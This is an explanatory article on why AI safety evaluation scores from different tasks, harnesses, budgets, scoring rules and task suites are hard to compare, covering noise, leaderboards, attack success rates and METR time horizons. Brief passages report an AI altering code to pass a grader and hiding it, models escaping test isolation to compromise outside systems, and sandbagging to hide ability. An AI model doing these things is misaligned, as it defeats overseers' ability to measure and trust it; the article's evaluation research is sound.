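# How to compare AI safety evaluations that differ in tasks, budgets and tools

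## What a safety evaluation score is made of

An AI safety evaluation is a test made up of tasks, a set-up in which an AI system works on them, and a rule for scoring the result. Companies that build AI systems, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly to learn whether a system could do serious harm (by hacking, say, or by helping someone build a weapon) and whether it behaves honestly when it has a choice. The result is usually a number that depends on a good deal besides the system, so people who compare numbers from different tests and testers are often wrong about which system is more capable or more dangerous.

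*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes an easy case in which three members of the network gave one model the same test and got different scores. The network links government bodies that test advanced AI. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems in mathematics. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. The American institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

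The teams swapped code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to answer parsing, in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to the limit on tokens, the word fragments a model writes. A parser that expects a different layout can mark a correct answer wrong, and a low token limit can cut off the model's reasoning before it gives an answer. After the teams fixed both problems, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

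On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the same institutes got three different scores for one model, this time without anyone making a mistake. They had chosen different prompts on purpose. The British institute got 73.3, the Singaporean institute 77.5, and the American institute, which had put the most work into its instructions, 82.7.

Harder tests have the same problem. METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, built a suite of research-engineering tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of these tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and published the result in the model's system card (2025), the document in which a developer describes its tests. The model averaged 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the score of a reference solution it was given and 1 is the score of an expert's solution. Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable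 to METR's reported scores" because of "internal infrastructural differences". It did not name those differences in that passage or estimate their size, so readers can't adjust one set of scores to compare it with the other.

### The parts of a score

It helps to write a score S as a function of everything that goes into it:

S = f(M, G, H, U, T, B, k, R, P) + e

Every term is a choice somebody made except the last, e, which is the chance variation in score when the same model repeats the same test.

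| Symbol | Part | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| M | Model | exact version, the company serving it, sampling settings, reasoning effort |
| G | Safeguards | refusals and filters, switched on or off |
| H | Harness | the software around the model that gives it prompts, memory and retries (also called a scaffold) |
| U | Tools | what the harness lets the model use, such as a command line or a browser |
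| T | Tasks | which problems, how many, in what format |
| B | Budget | tokens, time and money allowed per task |
| k | Attempts | how many tries count towards one result |
| R | Scoring rule | how testers extract an answer and decide whether it counts |
| P | Human baseline | the people whose performance gives the score its meaning |

Even M is less precisely defined than it looks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reported in a newsletter post that it had tested the open model GPT-OSS 120B through several hosting companies. One of them failed to pass on the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A table that listed those runs as low, medium and high effort would have contained the same configuration three times.

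Anyone testing a model for dangerous skills has to decide about G, because a model that refuses to write an attack scores zero however skilled it is. For its hacking tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran both the public model and a version trained only to be helpful, to make sure that its safety measures were not lowering the scores.

The harness can matter more than anything else on tasks where a model must act over many steps. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of mobile-app programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These counts are small, and the paper notes that computing effort was not matched. It also cites a case in which the same model, given the same prompt, spent 20 minutes and $9 on a computer game that did not work, then 6 hours and $200 on one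 that did, in a fuller harness with several agents. The harness (H) and the budget (B) both changed in that case, as they tend to do together.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different task sets (T). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of them for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. Anthropic picked out the 42 it judged to need more than an hour of an engineer's work, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of those. A commenter on *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* quotes METR's warning that its new measurements were not directly comparable with its earlier ones because it had updated the task set.

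The number of attempts has simple arithmetic behind it. Testers write pass@k for the rule that a task counts as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one in ten attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. Anthropic reported its hacking results as lying "between pass@5 and pass@30", which can cover a wide range of scores.

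A test's format and scoring rule can change what it measures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, illustrates this by asking the reader for the capital of Laos, first as an open question and then with four cities to choose from. The two versions give different kinds of evidence about what somebody knows. Changing the format can also make a large difference to AI systems' scores. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a preregistered study posted on the forum LessWrong, gave five leading models a test of social bias. 83% of their answers were safe when the items were multiple-choice, compared with 99.2% when the same items were open questions. The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 8.4 points to under 2.5.

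The meaning of a score often depends on which people the model is compared with. Anthropic had experts grade Claude's answers to 33 questions about biological weapons against answers from novices, people with a relevant degree and people with a relevant doctorate. Its threshold was for Claude to match or beat the doctorate holders on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27, and Claude beat them on 17. The same answers would presumably have looked far more alarming if compared only with the novices' answers.

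Part of a score is due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

Not every part of an evaluation affects the score every time, and nobody knows beforehand which parts will. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings on a 198-question science test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from noise.

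If two scores, S₁ and S₂, differ only in the model, M, then the difference between them is due to the model, give or take e. If the harness and the budget differ as well, any of the three could have contributed to the difference, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

The LessWrong study suggests that a given harness does not add the same number of points to every model. If it did, f would split into a(M) + b(H), and a tester could subtract b and compare what was left. The study measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with and without a harness that cuts a question into pieces, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the results. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 avoided sycophancy in 49.0% of cases and Llama 4 in 11.0%. With it, the figures were 32.2% and 29.8%, so the lead shrank from 38 points to about two. The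 average over all six models in the study rose by only about 2 points, and using that rise as the correction would have given an error of more than 16 points for both of these models.

The study also shows that a drop in scores can be attributed to the wrong cause. On other tests, this harness had lowered the safety scores, but the author traced much of the drop to the software accidentally discarding the multiple-choice options when it split up the questions. The apparent effect of H was therefore largely an effect of T.

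NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the same network of institutes under its new name, asks testers to record most of the parts in the table. It does not cover tests of AI agents, which act through tools over many steps, or tests of how a system tends to behave. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will turn to agents next.

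### Capability and behaviour

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries. In the hacking tests above, for example, testers give the model a vulnerable program and see whether it can break in. A behaviour evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes one based on some training exercises in which Claude had altered code to pass an automated grader and had hidden the change. Testers took the records of those sessions and asked the model to summarise its work, without asking about the change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the change 96.2% of the time.

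Whether a high score is good depends on what the tester counts. That 96.2% is a good result, but on another of Anthropic's tests, which counts eight kinds of misleading behaviour, a low score is better. A high score is also bad on a test of a dangerous capability, though it would be good on a test of ordinary programming. A table that mixes such tests and colours the high numbers green will therefore present some bad results as good.

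Capability and behaviour evaluations also fail differently. A capability evaluation run badly usually gives too low a number, because a poor harness or a tight budget keeps the system from showing what it can do. Testers call drawing out a system's best performance "elicitation". A behaviour evaluation measures a tendency in a particular situation, so there is no best performance to elicit. The tendency may change with the situation, or with whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

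Changing the harness and instructions can change a score greatly. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation during internal hacking tests and compromised systems outside the test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily its models attack systems that are off limits. According to Gertler and colleagues, the company reports that the measured tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the commercial product's harness and instructions rather than in the research set-up. They caution that this is the developer's own preliminary figure for one evaluation. Even so, a measured rate of such attacks can't be interpreted without knowing the harness.

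### When a ranking misleads

A ranking of AI models orders them by a score f(M, c), where M is the model and c is every other part of the configuration. Readers take the order to mean that the top model would beat the next one under the same c. But if c differs between rows, the table ranks whole configurations, and nobody has measured how the models compare under the same c. The ranking is misleading if the differences in c are large enough to change the order.

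The SQuAD2.0 results in the institutes' joint test, 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7, are all for the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. If a table listed them under three different model names, there would seem to be a clear winner, because the gaps are far larger than the margins of error the British and American institutes gave.

For scoring, the right remedy is to give every model an identical c. NAAIMES says that testers should always use the same criteria and graders. It is less strict about how the models produce their answers, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, and a score from an unsuitable prompt reveals little about what the model could do. Epoch AI sees the same trade-off with harnesses. A simple shared harness is usually enough for comparing models. Finding the limit of what a model can do takes the best harness available, but tuning a harness to each model makes direct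 comparison hard.

A fair ranking on one test also does not hold on the next. In the LessWrong study, the order of the models reversed from one safety benchmark to another, and the choice of benchmark accounted for 19.3% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 0.4% for the type of harness. The study used multiple-choice and similar tests, not long tasks, so the small share for harnesses may not hold for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calls comparison across the benchmarks it covers "nearly impossible", since each has its own environment, metrics, threat model and judge.

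People act on these comparisons all the same. Developers write score thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic used a 13-step virology task in this way for Claude 3.7 Sonnet: below 50% it would rule out the need for its next level of safeguards, above 80% it would rule it in, and anything between called for more testing. The model scored 69.7%. Ten more points, about what prompting alone had moved on SQuAD2.0, would have brought it to the upper line. (They are very different tests, so this gives only a feel for the size.)

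Outside reviewers use scores to check developers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report of February 2026, lists among the evidence METR's own estimates of the models' time horizons, a measure of how long a task they can complete. Regulators have begun to set requirements for evaluations. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to be reproducible and valid both inside and outside the test. The press prints the league tables, generally without the caveats.

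A score that is too low or too high can do harm. If a weak harness gets 45% out of a model on that virology task where a good one would get 85%, the developer could conclude that the danger is absent and release the model without the safeguards it needs. If the score is too high because the answers leaked into the training data, the developer could delay a harmless product or add filters that turn away working biologists, and people may take the next warning less seriously. On a test of honesty, the effects are reversed, and a score that is too high can lead people to trust a system they should be watching.

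## What a comparison between two scores claims

"A scored higher than B" describes two test results. "A is more capable than B" is a claim about the systems themselves, and so is "A is more dangerous than B". Getting from the results to either claim takes four premises:

1. Both scores estimate the same quantity.
2. That quantity is the one the reader cares about.
3. The two set-ups differ only in the thing under comparison.
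4. The gap between the scores is larger than the noise.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

Two scores can estimate different quantities even when they come from the same tasks. Tau2-bench is a public test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) found that counting a Tau2-bench task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over the single-attempt rate. An agent scored on the best of four attempts could therefore lead an equally good agent scored on one attempt by almost 20 points.

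A fair comparison may also measure the wrong thing. Suppose A and B take the same test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens, in the same set-up, and A wins by a wide margin. A knows more, but if it refuses nearly every harmful request and B answers them, B is probably the more dangerous model. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, warns that knowledge scores alone overstate the risk from a model that refuses, while refusal rates alone understate the risk from a model whose few answers are usable. A test's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed about as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported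 claim about capability does not show that a benchmark result holds in practice, so showing that a model is more dangerous takes more evidence than showing that it is more capable.

Differences in set-up can produce a gap between two scores even when the models are the same. Huang reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored from 42.1% to 98.9% on the telecom part of tau2-bench, depending on which of four run modes the testers used. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing infrastructure can move coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between models on the leaderboard. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, says that a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how testers elicited the performance.

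Chance can produce a gap too. In the Canadian guide's example, a model that answered 87 of 100 questions correctly might have been no better than one that answered 83.

### How large a gap has to be

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. A model may answer the same question differently each time (prediction noise), and a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained (data noise). The variances add up:

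total variance = prediction variance + data variance

Averaging the results of many runs reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise, because the questions stay the same.

If a model gets a share p of N questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has 164 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is √2 times as large, and the usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times that, so the gap has to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

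Testers can detect much smaller gaps by comparing the models question by question. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so part of the data noise cancels out. Wang estimates that this pairing, together with averaging over repeated runs, reduces the detectable gap on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing requires both models' results on each question, which a table of published averages doesn't contain.

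One error bar per model may not be enough, because the noise in a paired gap depends on how alike the two models' answers are and so can differ from pair to pair. Wang found that this noise is fairly uniform across pairs within most tests. As a rule of thumb, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score.

The scores of agents that work over many steps vary between runs, even on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was selected. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be due to chance.

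Which sources of noise matter depends on what the comparison claims. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because generalized accuracy has wider margins of error. People who say that one model is more capable than another usually mean that its generalized accuracy is higher.

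### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 post *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* sorts the claims that outside testers make into three kinds, each of which needs its own set-up.

Testers who use strong elicitation claim that a system can complete a certain type of task when they do their best to draw out its performance. They should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The claim is about one system. If testers give each of two systems its own best set-up, OpenAI wants them to label the result a system-to-system comparison.

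In a controlled comparison, testers claim that one system outperforms another under a shared set-up. They keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and run the systems either in one harness or in a small set of harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI's example is METR's work on time horizons, which uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting for every system in a batch, with a few reusable harnesses. When METR enlarged its task set and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new set-up.

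To support a claim about safeguards, testers have to specify an attacker and then mount the strongest attack that person could credibly manage on a stated budget. If they try only simple prompts, a good result shows little more than that the system resists simple prompts. But an unrealistic budget may make a weakness look worse or more likely than it is.

One experiment often can't support two of these claims. If the shared harness lacks a feature that B depends on, A could win the controlled comparison even though B would win with both systems at their best, and both results would be correct.

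OpenAI's scheme does not cover most behaviour evaluations. A footnote says the post does not try to resolve how outside testers should evaluate misalignment or a system's tendencies, partly because nobody yet understands well enough how the harness affects them.

### Ranking models or ranking complete systems

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same test of agents. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* that this difference can mean at least two things. If both models ran in the same harness on the same budget, the difference supports a claim about the models, at least in that harness. If each team built its own agent around its model, the difference supports only a claim about the complete agents.

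The paper uses motor racing as an analogy. A test bench compares engines under the same load, while a Formula 1 lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both are worth measuring, but a faster lap doesn't show that a car has the better engine.

Two decisions determine what a score measures. The "candidate boundary" separates what is being tested from its surroundings. It may contain only the model, or also its prompts, memory and tools. The "condition policy" sets whether everything outside that boundary stays fixed or varies according to a plan. Any other systematic difference between two runs is a confound. A better memory system, for example, is a confound in a test of models but a legitimate advantage in a test of complete agents.

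In a robustness test, testers keep the model or agent fixed, change the conditions outside it, and report the range of scores. The range shows how much the result depends on the conditions they tried, though no finite list of conditions covers everything that could happen in use.

Whether to compare models in a fixed harness or as complete systems depends on the decision being made. A company that wants to swap one model for another in an existing product needs to know how the models compare in a fixed harness. Comparing complete systems seems more relevant to judging danger, because a determined attacker would use the best harness available. But a ranking of systems can go out of date as soon as somebody builds a better harness for one of the models.

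A shared harness may not be neutral, either. Zhu and colleagues warn that when a harness was developed around one model, testing another model in it may measure how well that model fits the harness. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a shared harness for coding agents. This could favour OpenAI's models, so it would be worth repeating the comparison in another developer's harness.

Zhu and colleagues want leaderboards to rank models and systems separately, since one model may lead in the reference harness while another powers the strongest complete agent. Averaging the two rankings would not show which model or which system is best. They wrote mainly about ordinary agents, and they say that extending the argument to safety evaluations needs further study.

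### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the system to comply. Researchers use these rates to say that one system is safer than another, or that one attack works better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that for such comparisons to be meaningful, the quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

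A medical trial illustrates conceptual coherence. It would be wrong to call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. Comparisons of attacks can make a similar mistake. In one published case, a new method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%, but the new method's figure came from the best of 392 responses to each request and the rival's from a single response. By the pass@k formula, a request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The two rates therefore can't show which method is better, and a larger sample would only measure the same two mismatched quantities more precisely.

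Measurement validity can fail when the judge makes mistakes. The judge is whoever or whatever decides that an attack succeeded, and it is often another AI model. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally safe systems, with α = 0.5 for both, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and mislabels 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 0.46. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 0.60. A judge with equal overall accuracy on two equally safe systems can therefore make one look worse, because the proportions of its two kinds of error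 differ between them.

This happens with real systems. The paper cites researchers who found that their judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The requests in an evaluation may not represent harm well. One published set contained ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against OpenAI's usage policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A system should answer the allowed requests, but doing so worsens its safety score.

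### Labelling each pair on a leaderboard

A list of ten systems makes 45 pairwise claims, one for every two systems on it. In September 2026, Huang proposed a procedure for checking such claims one pair at a time. Slightly simplified, it goes like this:

1. State the terms of the comparison: which kinds of task count and with what weight, who or what decides that a task is solved, how to calculate the uncertainty, and how small a gap is too small to matter. Huang uses 2 percentage points when there is no better figure.
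2. Check that both systems attempted every kind of task that has weight. If they didn't, the pair is *unsupported*.
3. Calculate each system's success rate on each kind of task, then average those rates using the stated weights.
4. Take the difference between the two averages and put a 95% interval around it, for example by resampling the tasks many times.
5. If both experts and an automatic judge have marked the runs, see whether they choose the same winner. If they don't, the pair is *verifier-sensitive*.
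6. If the interval includes zero, or the gap is smaller than the margin, the pair is *underpowered*.
7. If the stated weights give a clear win to the system that the leaderboard put lower, or clearly move the gap by more than the margin, the pair is *target-sensitive*.
8. If none of these applies, the pair is *stable*.

The procedure records every problem a pair has, but the headline label is the first one that applies in the order above. It also calculates how far the weights would have to shift towards the tasks where the trailing system does better before the leader lost its lead. Huang tested the procedure on simulated data with known labels, and it gave the right label in 95.7% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario.

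The problems in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from 12 software projects in unequal numbers. On its leaderboard, a submission built on Claude 4.5 Opus solved 79.2% of the problems, and one built on Doubao-Seed-Code solved 78.8%. If every project gets equal weight, the scores become 76.8% and 78.0%, and their order reverses. But the new gap of 1.2 points is smaller than the 2-point margin, so neither submission counts as better under the procedure.

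Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 were underpowered, five were stable and one was target-sensitive, so a closer look at a close pair usually left it unresolved and seldom reversed it. When Huang used a stricter interval that allows for the number of comparisons, none of the 45 leads held up. More tasks wouldn't necessarily settle them, because some of the true gaps may be smaller than 2 points.

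These pairs come from the top of one crowded leaderboard, so the scores within each pair are unusually close, and systems further apart should be easier to separate. The leaderboard measures programming, not safety, so the proportion of unsettled pairs on a safety test may be quite different.

Changing who marks the work can change the winner. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 runs by four agents on web tasks, which experts and automatic judges both marked. By the experts' verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best agent. By the verdicts of a judge based on GPT-4o-mini, it was GPT-4o. That judge overestimated success by 7.9 points overall. Even the experts' choice was a narrow one: with equal weight on the three groups of tasks that all four agents had attempted, Claude scored 30.0% and GPT-4o 27.6%, with margins of error of more than five points either way. (A comparison across all four groups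 was unsupported, since Llama 3.3 had no runs on one of them.)

Accounting for cost can also change which system ranks first. On tau2-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet led four systems on success alone, but o4-mini overtook it when Huang used the same capability data and subtracted about five points of success for each dollar spent per run.

### Partial orders

A leaderboard ranks every pair of entries, whether or not the evidence supports the ranking. A partial order ranks some pairs and leaves the others unranked. Its rankings can't form a cycle, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C.

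Clear wins on a single test fit this pattern, at least with ordinary standard errors. If A's lead over B and B's lead over C each exceed 1.96 standard errors, so does A's lead over C, because it is the sum of the other two leads and the standard error of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard errors.

Two systems can both be unsettled against a third even when one of them is clearly ahead of the other. Suppose A, B and C score 60, 56 and 52, and a gap must reach 6 points to count. The 4-point gaps leave A and B unsettled, and B and C too, but A is clearly ahead of C by 8 points. Treating "unsettled" as "equal" would therefore wrongly give all three systems the same rank.

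A partial order is also useful when a test measures several things that have no common unit. *FUSE* reports a model's knowledge on a statistical ability scale, its resistance to attack and the harm in its answers as points on marking schemes, and its refusals as a proportion. These scores can't be meaningfully added, so the framework compares models on each measure separately. Under the simplest rule, model A counts as more dangerous than model B only if it is at least as dangerous on every measure and more dangerous on at least one. If A knows more but also refuses more, neither model is ranked above the other.

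That rule can leave many pairs unranked. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) developed a finer rule for machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. It compares classifiers over many data sets and several measures of quality at once, and it can rank more pairs because it also uses what is known about the size of the differences. It is still designed to leave a pair unranked when the evidence is too thin. Somebody who has to choose a single system may then need to decide how much each measure matters. This is a value judgement, and ordinary rankings also depend on one, though it usually goes unstated.

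### What two lower bounds can establish

Capability evaluations mostly produce lower bounds, which show that a system can do at least a certain amount but not where its limit lies. A system that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget or a better harness. OpenAI says that testers should not present a score as a ceiling when performance is still rising with the budget.

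Write s for a system's measured score and c for the best score it could reach. Leaving noise aside, two such results show that

c_A ≥ s_A and c_B ≥ s_B

Suppose system A scores 60%, system B scores 40%, and a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. A has reached the threshold, and B may have too, because its best possible score could be anything from 40% up. For the same reason, the results don't show that A is more capable than B. With better elicitation, B might reach 80% and A only 65%. To show that A is more capable, testers would need evidence that B's best possible score is below 60%.

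*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that testers who only observe behaviour can't establish a ceiling on a system's ability unless the system cooperates, because a capable system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. In the paper's theoretical model, stronger elicitation does not remove the problem, although an evaluator that can draw finer distinctions may. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is therefore assuming that the model did not sandbag.

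*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating capability results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. For example, a developer with a threshold of 50% might act on a score of 40%. The developer can't determine how wide the margin should be from the score alone, because the score doesn't show how much capability the testers missed.

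A controlled comparison can still show that system A did better than system B under the shared conditions, but it doesn't show which would do better if each were performing at its limit.

A lower bound also depends on the successes being real. If a system scored 60% because it had seen the answers or fooled the scoring software, it may be unable to do 60% of the tasks honestly. A successful attack on a safeguard shows that an attacker with those resources can get through, but a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would have worked.

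## Different task distributions

Any evaluation takes its tasks from a larger population and gives some kinds more weight than others, often by including more of them. The population and its weights are the evaluation's task distribution. If one tester picks harder tasks than another, the same system will get different scores even when the harness, budget and scoring rule are identical.

A common measure of difficulty might avoid this problem. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need to complete it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Because time horizons are given in minutes or hours, people tend to treat horizons from different sets of tasks as comparable.

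### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. The shortest 66 are single steps, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The remaining seven are eight-hour research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench.

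METR paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and scored each run as a success or a failure. It weighted each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so nine variants of one task count as much as three unrelated tasks.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

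p = sigmoid(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time people take, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averaged about 0.6 per doubling on the original suite, so doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

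To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

log₂ h − log₂ t = ln(0.8/0.2)/β = 1.386/0.6 ≈ 2.3

The 80% horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about five times shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of 120 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The agent itself usually needs less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes current estimates, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite, but on tasks of 90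 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The slope can change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose A has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.4, while B has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.8. At 80% success, A's horizon is 22 minutes and B's is 36. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a similar result. The model's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes was a record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. A reader comparing models for reliability could easily use the 50% horizon when the 80% horizon is more relevant.

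### Why equal length does not mean equal difficulty

For the agent with the 120-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 77% on a test made up of 30-minute tasks and 23% on a test made up of eight-hour tasks. The method is attractive because the agent's horizon is 120 minutes on both tests, even though its average scores are very different.

Comparing time horizons between two tests works only if tasks that take people equally long are equally hard for AI systems on both. Kwa and colleagues say that even within METR's suite, tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models, so every model will have a longer horizon on a suite that happens to include the easier ones. Since this error affects all the models, METR is more confident in the trend than in any particular model's horizon.

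The algebra shows which errors cancel. Suppose that the length t′ a tester records for each task is related to the length METR would have given it by

t′ = c × t^b

The horizon then changes in the same way, from h to c × h^b. If b is 1, every horizon is multiplied by c, so the ratio between two models' horizons and the doubling time of the trend stay the same. If b is 2, the measured doubling time halves, even though the models are the same.

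When Kwa and colleagues applied METR's method to SWE-bench Verified, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own suite for 2024 models. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too low, particularly for the easier problems. Such errors would stretch the scale, as a b of more than 1 does.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This supports METR's greater confidence in the trend than in the horizons themselves. However, the doubling time could also change if the stronger people had worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

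Equal ratios between time horizons may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

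### How the horizon moved when METR changed its tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228, and it also moved to different testing software. METR attributes most of the resulting changes in horizon to the new tasks and to random noise, and a relatively small share to the software. Seven models have both an old and a new estimate in its table:

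| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

All seven stayed in the same order. The distances between them did not hold up as well. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, and the two versions of GPT-4 ended up almost level. (Both were in the range where Fithian finds difficulty nearly flat, so a small change in the tasks could have moved their horizons a long way.)

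Comparing estimates from different versions of the suite can reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5, had only an old-suite estimate in that table, 173 minutes. This is lower than GPT-5's new-suite estimate of 214 minutes, but higher than GPT-5's old-suite estimate of 138 minutes.

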